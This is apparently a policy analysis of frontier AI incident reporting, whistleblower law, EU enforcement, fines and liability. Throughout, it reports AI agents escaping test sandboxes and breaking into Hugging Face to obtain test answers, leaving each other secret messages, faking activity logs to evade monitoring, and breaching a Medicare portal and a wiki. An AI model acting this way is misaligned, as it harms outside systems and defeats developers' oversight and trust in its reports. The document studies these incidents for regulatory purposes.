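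On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements alone would be weak evidence, since executives can share an opinion without committing their companies to anything. American law also generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for regulation. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they found private promises to delay particular models.

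A waiver could let companies share test results and coordinate delays, but it could also give them cover to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. Limiting the waiver to safety and having officials attend the meetings would reduce that risk. A growth limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because companies would all follow the same public rule and would not need private agreements with each other.

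## Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Officials can't restrict a dangerous model if they don't know anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a developer's notice to a public authority that one of its models has caused harm, or has behaved in a way that could lead to harm. The authority can use the report to limit the damage, warn other companies and see whether the same failure keeps happening.

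Other developers can also learn from a disclosed incident. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three break-ins by Anthropic's models, the company's Kyla Guru told California legislators on August 10, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). California's reporting law did not require either company to disclose anything.

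### What developers must report, and how quickly

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

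Only deception is reportable before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, though the fine for failing to report applies only to large ones. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Reports about models below the compute threshold are optional, however serious the incident. That gap already matters, because one of the models in Anthropic's three incidents was not a frontier model, according to Guru.

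| Measure | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
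| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to BillTrack50, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

A short reporting deadline does little if the company can delay its start. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a New York deadline that starts when the developer determines that an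 incident has occurred.

Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on March 1 and finish investigating on March 22. The Illinois report would be due on March 4 and, under the memo's wording, the New York report on March 25. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so its deadline could be March 16 or April 6, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

The European deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies can therefore report quickly and add details later. California allows amended reports but doesn't require them.

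Federal proposals are less settled. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report safety incidents, but Trahan's rewrite changes that part of the bill. The "covered incidents" in the AI Kill Switch Act are triggers for shutdown orders, and its deadlines for companies are for contesting those orders, not for reporting incidents. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would keep incident reporting voluntary.

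### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The escaped agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The main reason is that no listed harm occurred, and losing control of a model isn't enough by itself to require a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

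The deception category is harder to judge. According to Mission Local's account of an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs were reportable if they showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Snow testified about two weeks before the investigators and OpenAI published their detailed findings. The office has not changed its position, and a spokesperson later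 told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, avoided the question. He said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings and that he couldn't classify the incident until the company finished its investigation.

The prototype was unreleased, but that makes no difference in California because SB 53 also covers internal models and its reporting form has a question specifically about internal use.

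New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result once their laws apply. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as closely tracking SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois requirements substantially the same. However, MS Law Group lists loss of control as reportable in Illinois without mentioning any injury, so the breach would be reportable there if Illinois officials read their law that way.

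The European code, which OpenAI has signed, is the most likely to have required a report, because its five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could argue that an internal prototype was never on the EU market, but that defense would be weak for GPT-5.6, which it released to the public on July 9, while the attack was under way.

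The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the breach, since it exempts structured tests and unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk has the same harm thresholds as California's, so any reporting duty tied to that definition would not cover the breach either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the breach.

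### What an earlier report could have changed

By the time OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, shut it down and told the public. An official notice on July 21 would have done little to limit the damage, and the more useful warnings had appeared inside OpenAI weeks earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission |
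| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 4–6 | An outage leads OpenAI to discover that agents have compromised an internal system; it fixes the flaw and resumes training |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board, and the main attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

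The first two entries come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the dates of the main attack come from Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July 4 outage and reports that OpenAI did not connect its test to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

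If the law had treated the June 27 alert as reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, eight days before the main attack, and a 15-day deadline on July 12, in the middle of it. Even the faster report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and called OpenAI. But having to write one might have made OpenAI's staff think harder about letting the test continue.

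The delay was much longer in the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even if the breach happened on June 30, the delay was at least nine weeks. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting that day would have expired on July 3, and a 15-day deadline on July 15. Under either deadline, the portal's operators could have started checking what the agent had reached and closing the gap it used weeks earlier.

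That calculation assumes OpenAI knew about the breach when it happened. If the company discovered it only in late August while reviewing old logs, it could have waited until September to report it and still met a 15-day deadline. In that case, the rules would need to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

An American reporting deadline might not have helped Australia. Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, so it would probably fall below SB 53's harm thresholds. SB 53 reports go to California, which may pass them to the federal government but has no duty to warn foreign governments. A rule requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter would be simpler and faster, and wouldn't depend on the victim's location. Australia is considering its own legislation.

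### Who sees the reports

Reports to California are exempt from its public-records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that companies can have material they call trade secrets removed even from the copies sent to legislators. Illinois likewise exempts some of the information it collects, according to BillTrack50. Anyone may report an incident to California through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the state is required to review only the reports from developers.

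No official count of incident reports is available yet. If California's first yearly summary, due in January, covers only one or two incidents, the state may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying the company. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because a company with no qualifying incident has nothing to report.

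Known incidents far outnumber those that meet the legal definition. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from voluntary company disclosures. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Even so, their findings were far more detailed than the short statement SB 53 would have required. A reporting law could set minimum requirements for outside investigations as well as a deadline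 for the first notice.

### How many incidents should count?

Supporters of broader definitions want reports of near misses, in which a model does something dangerous but causes little harm. A model that breaks into a website today may break into a hospital next year, and a report of the first incident offers a chance to fix the problem before it does more harm. Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" because a very significant cyberattack might still cause less than $1 billion in damage.

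This view has gained support since the summer. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself wanted SB 53 amended to expand its safeguards. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November included expanded reporting, but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

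The wording of a reporting rule determines whether a small agency would receive more reports than it could read, which is the usual objection to such rules. A rule requiring Anthropic to report every case in which a model entered an outside system would have produced three reports from its 141,000 logs. A rule requiring it to report every attempt to leave a test environment would have produced about 1,400 if one log in a hundred contained such an attempt. The first rule would be easy to administer and would also have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

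Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The fear is realistic. American corporations have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Anthropic found its three cases only by looking for them, and a developer that expects punishment may stop looking or tell its engineers not to write down their suspicions.

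American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI developers could receive similar protection for near misses, but not for concealment or for harm they cause recklessly.

California could require reports of near misses without creating a new system, because large developers already send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Developers could list attempted escapes in those summaries, but would have to report actual break-ins and losses of control within days. The current definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, since it did not cover the most prominent incident of the law's first year. The concern that a broader definition would produce too many reports is mostly a reason to draft it carefully.

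### Who can speak up

Reporting laws depend on companies to identify their own failures. Whistleblower protections give employees a way to tell officials when a company doesn't.

| | California SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and independent contractors |
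| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and failures to address serious dangers |
| Where they can take it | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The AI Office's encrypted reporting tool, national authorities or the company | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or supervisors |
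| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation; attorney's fees | Set by national law; the employer must justify its treatment of the worker | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

California's SB 53 protects a small group of whistleblowers. A software engineer who found a serious problem by accident might not be "responsible" for risk and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the bill before it passed, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted. That excludes many of the outside testers developers hire to find dangerous behavior.

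Suppose an OpenAI safety employee disagreed with the June 27 decision to let the test continue and warned the attorney general. The employee would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the activity posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The danger would have been hard to show, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone outside the company. The employee would do better to argue that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework, which violates SB 53 even if nobody gets hurt. A vague framework makes such a violation harder for both whistleblowers and regulators to show.

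An employee who faced retaliation would have a fairly strong case in court. The employee must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in a dismissal, for example. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

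Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though the state's general employment law still applies. The Illinois law protects employees who report violations in good faith.

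The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials after reporting. The EU's general protections against retaliation did not cover reports of AI Act violations until August 2, 2026, so for the first eight months, people could report anonymously but had less protection if their employer worked out who they were.

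Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover a wider range of dangers than SB 53 because it has no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold. A worker would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Arbitration agreements could not take away that right. The bill would fill the largest gaps in SB 53 for contractors in California and staff outside the safety teams.

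Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes the press among its protected channels for whistleblowers. European law protects public disclosures in limited circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. An American employee who thinks regulators are ignoring a warning has much less protection when telling a reporter, even though the public learned of several of this year's incidents from news coverage.

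## Enforcement, fines and liability

The European Commission has more ways to act on a breach than any American authority, and it began using them in August. American states rely on fines that an attorney general has to win in court. Fines do not compensate the people a model has harmed, who usually have to sue the developer themselves.

### From the first letter to the last sanction

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about how a company tests its models and limits their risks, and reserves its formal powers for when those talks are not enough.

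If officials suspect that a developer did not test a new model's hacking skills thoroughly enough, their first formal step under the European Commission's *Article 91* is to request documents and answers. The request must include a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

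The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials demand far more access than an ordinary customer has. It covers source code, weights and the servers that run the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. CAISI, by contrast, gets only the access that a company agrees to give.

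If the tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks, officials can require the developer to reduce the risk, for instance by offering the model only to vetted security firms. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets officials require the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer first offers its own commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can resolve a case by promising to change their conduct.

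In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach of the Act as well as a risk of serious damage. A developer that had followed every rule but still built a dangerous model could therefore argue that the emergency power did not apply, and officials would have to evaluate the model before keeping it off the market.

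Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the end of the breach. Each formal step, even a new information request, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

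The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The same maximum applies whether the company broke a safety duty, misled officials, ignored a corrective measure or withheld access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but the official text does not contain one.

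The two limits are equal for a company with turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit is higher, so a startup with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30 percent of its annual turnover. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

### The first requests

The Commission had sent its first requests for information by August 26, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives August 29, which cannot be right.

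The Commission confirmed them on September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the weekend before, which may explain the confusion.

The requests went to two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft by people or other AI systems. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission asked what access outside evaluators get, what the companies do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close talks with them.

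The other group was more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or joined the informal talks. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. These requests could well lead to the first fines, because an official can check within minutes whether a summary is on a company's website, while proving that a company's hacking tests were inadequate would take much longer.

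The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had briefed officials on their July incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On November 6 the AI Office sent the two companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which cases affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their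 safety practices, and about claims that newer models are harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the gaps exist because the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Officials would need to examine the companies' monitoring systems, preferably through an evaluation with employee-level access, because sending more letters cannot fix this problem.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the requests as an investigation. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that a formal investigation could follow.

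### Does the Act cover an escaped test model?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties for systemic-risk models begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says it never released the model mainly responsible.

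The official's reading seems a stretch for that model, because a model isn't on sale just because it broke into a company's servers. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6, the other model in the attack, which OpenAI did release. It could also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its questions, which is a separate offense from breaching the safety duties.

In the German case, OpenAI has filed an EU incident report about the wiki that its agents took over in May. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear whether the rules required a report. If OpenAI filed it as a precaution, a company with lawyers more cautious about disclosure might not have filed one.

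### How hard to push

The unit that would evaluate frontier models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official gives slightly different figures, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

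By any of these counts, the evaluation unit has roughly one person for each company that received a letter in August. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and thinks the first three to six months will "set the tone for years." In July, SaferAI and others urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence, while a Commission official spoke of "constructive dialogue" with providers.

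Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went further in a November open letter. They called on officials to follow up their own requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and test results independently. At this stage, that ability would help more than a large fine, because the strictest duties depend heavily on what developers report about themselves.

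Pressure from the US government gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before enforcing the AI Act strictly. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price." Most leading frontier developers are American, so strict enforcement would probably draw the same complaint.

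Fines under the AI Act may come slowly, judging by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of those rules taking effect but issued no fines in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, about 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine would come around December 2028, when today's models will be long out of date. The powers to test and restrict models matter more for safety, and using them may also be less provocative than imposing fines of hundreds of millions of euros.

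### What American authorities can fine

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The fines apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a false statement about risk, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. New York's attorney general will enforce similar duties from January. From 2028, Illinois will also be able to fine developers for breaking their frameworks.

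| Measure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $1 million a day for denying a verifier access or not answering its report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

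The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated the fines down to a tenth of those amounts before signing the bill.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the largest possible EU fine is 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 600 times a $1 million state fine. The company takes in $600 million in about 11 days and $1 million in about 26 minutes. State fines can add up because California's limit applies to each violation, but a company that failed to publish reports for four models might still owe only $4 million.

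The AI Kill Switch Act's daily fines would reach the EU maximum after 300 days at the lower rate, or 30 days at the higher one. They would also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The $20 billion company takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine of $20 million a day and keep more than half its revenue. A company at the bill's minimum revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than even the lower fine. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue would put similar pressure on both.

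### Who pays the victims

California and New York do not let victims sue for violations of their frontier AI laws. Victims have to rely on ordinary civil law, which mostly developed long before AI.

The usual claim is negligence. A victim must show that the developer owed them a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), that it failed to take those precautions, and that the failure caused the harm.

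American judges sometimes decide what is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If an extra week of monitoring costs $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it looks negligent.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities. For instance, a builder who uses dynamite pays for the neighbor's cracked walls even if the crew did everything correctly.

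If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the breach, it could point to the June 27 alert, when OpenAI's staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI could reply that nobody had reason to expect an attack on another company. Under strict liability, that argument would be irrelevant, and Hugging Face would have to prove only that the agents broke in and how much the damage cost. Under either rule, a California law in force since January would bar OpenAI from defending itself in the state's courts by saying that the agents acted on their own.

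As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face was clearly a third party, since it had no part in OpenAI's test. A customer whose own AI agent deleted its database probably would not be one and would have to rely on its contract. Misuse is harder to classify, because a criminal who asks a model for help with a weapon intends the result even though the developer does not.

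That description suggests that this liability does not depend on carelessness, which would make it a limited form of strict liability. Protecting outsiders first is sensible because a company attacked by an escaped agent never agreed to any risk, while a customer can negotiate terms or choose another model.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so it will apply strict liability to AI products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People injured by defective software will not have to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

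### Why the states turned to disclosure

In 2024, California nearly adopted a broader liability rule, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), it would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or "materially enabled" critical harms. It would also have required cloud companies to monitor customers' AI development, which raised fears of surveillance.

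Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If the training compute cost $250 million, the maximum fine would have been $25 million for the first violation and $75 million for each later one.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to basing the rules on a model's size and cost instead of the risk of its use. Yet SB 53 kept a compute threshold and dropped SB 1047's liability rule. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the turn toward transparency in California, New York and Michigan partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Large developers' support for disclosure also made disclosure rules easier to pass.

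The New York legislature's 2025 bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the final law does not include that ban.

### Small fines against uncertain lawsuits

Some critics think the state fines are too small to deter a large company, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a new model will bring in $10 million a day, and its developer skips a two-week test that it had promised in its framework. Releasing the model early earns the developer $140 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. A $600 million fine would deter it if it put the chance of paying above about 23 percent.

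A company that breaks the law can lose more than the fine. Wright reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market. If a state proved that either had lied about its safety practices, shareholders might sue for far more than $1 million. The threat of such lawsuits strengthens California's ban on false statements, but it does little to deter a company that openly admits that its precautions are weak.

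Liability has no such ceiling, because damages rise with the harm. Regulators also do not need to know in advance which precautions a developer should take. But liability works only if victims can win, and proving causation may be difficult. Suppose a model helps a criminal who had a 60 percent chance of succeeding without it. A civil court generally asks whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, so the victims would lose, even though the model made the attack more likely to succeed.

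This objection is serious for cases of misuse but much weaker for escaped agents, whose logs can show what they did step by step if the developer kept accurate records. The EU directive also helps by letting judges presume causation when the claimant has shown that the link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Liability would therefore give it a reason to spend only about a tenth of what the danger justifies. Insurance could cover some of the difference, but insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on and may exclude them from coverage.

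Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It eventually required all reactor owners to carry insurance and to pay into a shared fund after an accident at any reactor, and it capped total liability. A shared fund could suit frontier AI, since each of the few companies would have a financial reason to object to a careless rival. But the fund would not cover the worst disasters, so liability can only supplement testing and stop orders.

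Developers of open-weight models would be the most exposed to liability. They cannot monitor what users do, and someone else may remove a model's safeguards within hours. If developers had to pay for every later misuse, universities and small companies might stop publishing models that are mostly useful. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption protects hobbyists but not a large company that gives away weights to attract customers.

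A blanket exemption for open models would go too far, because only the developer can decide to publish the weights, and that decision is irreversible. A negligence rule could instead base liability on what the developer knew at the time. A company would have a good defense if it had tested its model with the safeguards removed and found no dangerous abilities, but not if it published the weights without running the test or after seeing a bad result.

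## Federal law, state law and what developers ask for

Most of the binding duties on frontier developers in the United States come from state laws, which Congress could build on or override. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, and Congress can choose how much state law a statute preempts.

Suppose Congress required large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to undergo audits, while Illinois required an audit every year. If the federal law were a floor, the Illinois duty would stand, and a company would have to do both. If the federal law were a ceiling that covered audits, the company could dismiss its auditor, and Illinois could not bring the duty back even after a serious accident. In a state with no frontier law, the company would have to publish a framework either way.

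Supporters of preemption first asked for a moratorium, which goes further than a ceiling because it blocks state regulation but sets no federal rule.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 Sen. Ted Cruz tried to use the federal budget bill to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that enforced them anyway would have lost federal money. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed removing the provision, and on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. In September Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports two failed attempts to attach preemption to unrelated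 bills and a plan to try a third time by adding it to a package on children's online safety.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify those laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but Commerce's list had stalled by about May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

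An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue, but a judge would have to find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. A conflict would be hard to show because Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The department's task force could argue that a state is burdening interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against a California pork rule that mainly affected farmers in other states. A similar challenge to SB 53 would be difficult because the law does not favor Californian companies over others.

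### A letter to Utah

The administration has also pressured state legislators directly. This year Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and former Google sales manager, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286. It used California's compute and revenue thresholds. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation. The bill would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to access.

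On February 12 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill." The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, so defying the White House evidently did not turn most of the party's primary voters against him.

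HB 286 was no more burdensome than SB 53 for most purposes, and a Republican proposed it in a Republican state. The letter therefore suggests that the administration objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, not just to strict rules from Democratic states.

### The White House framework and the FTC

The four-page framework that the White House sent Congress on March 20 was consistent with that position. It has no legal force. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the framework's central recommendation, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development." The framework also proposed that states not penalize a developer when someone else uses its product to break the law.

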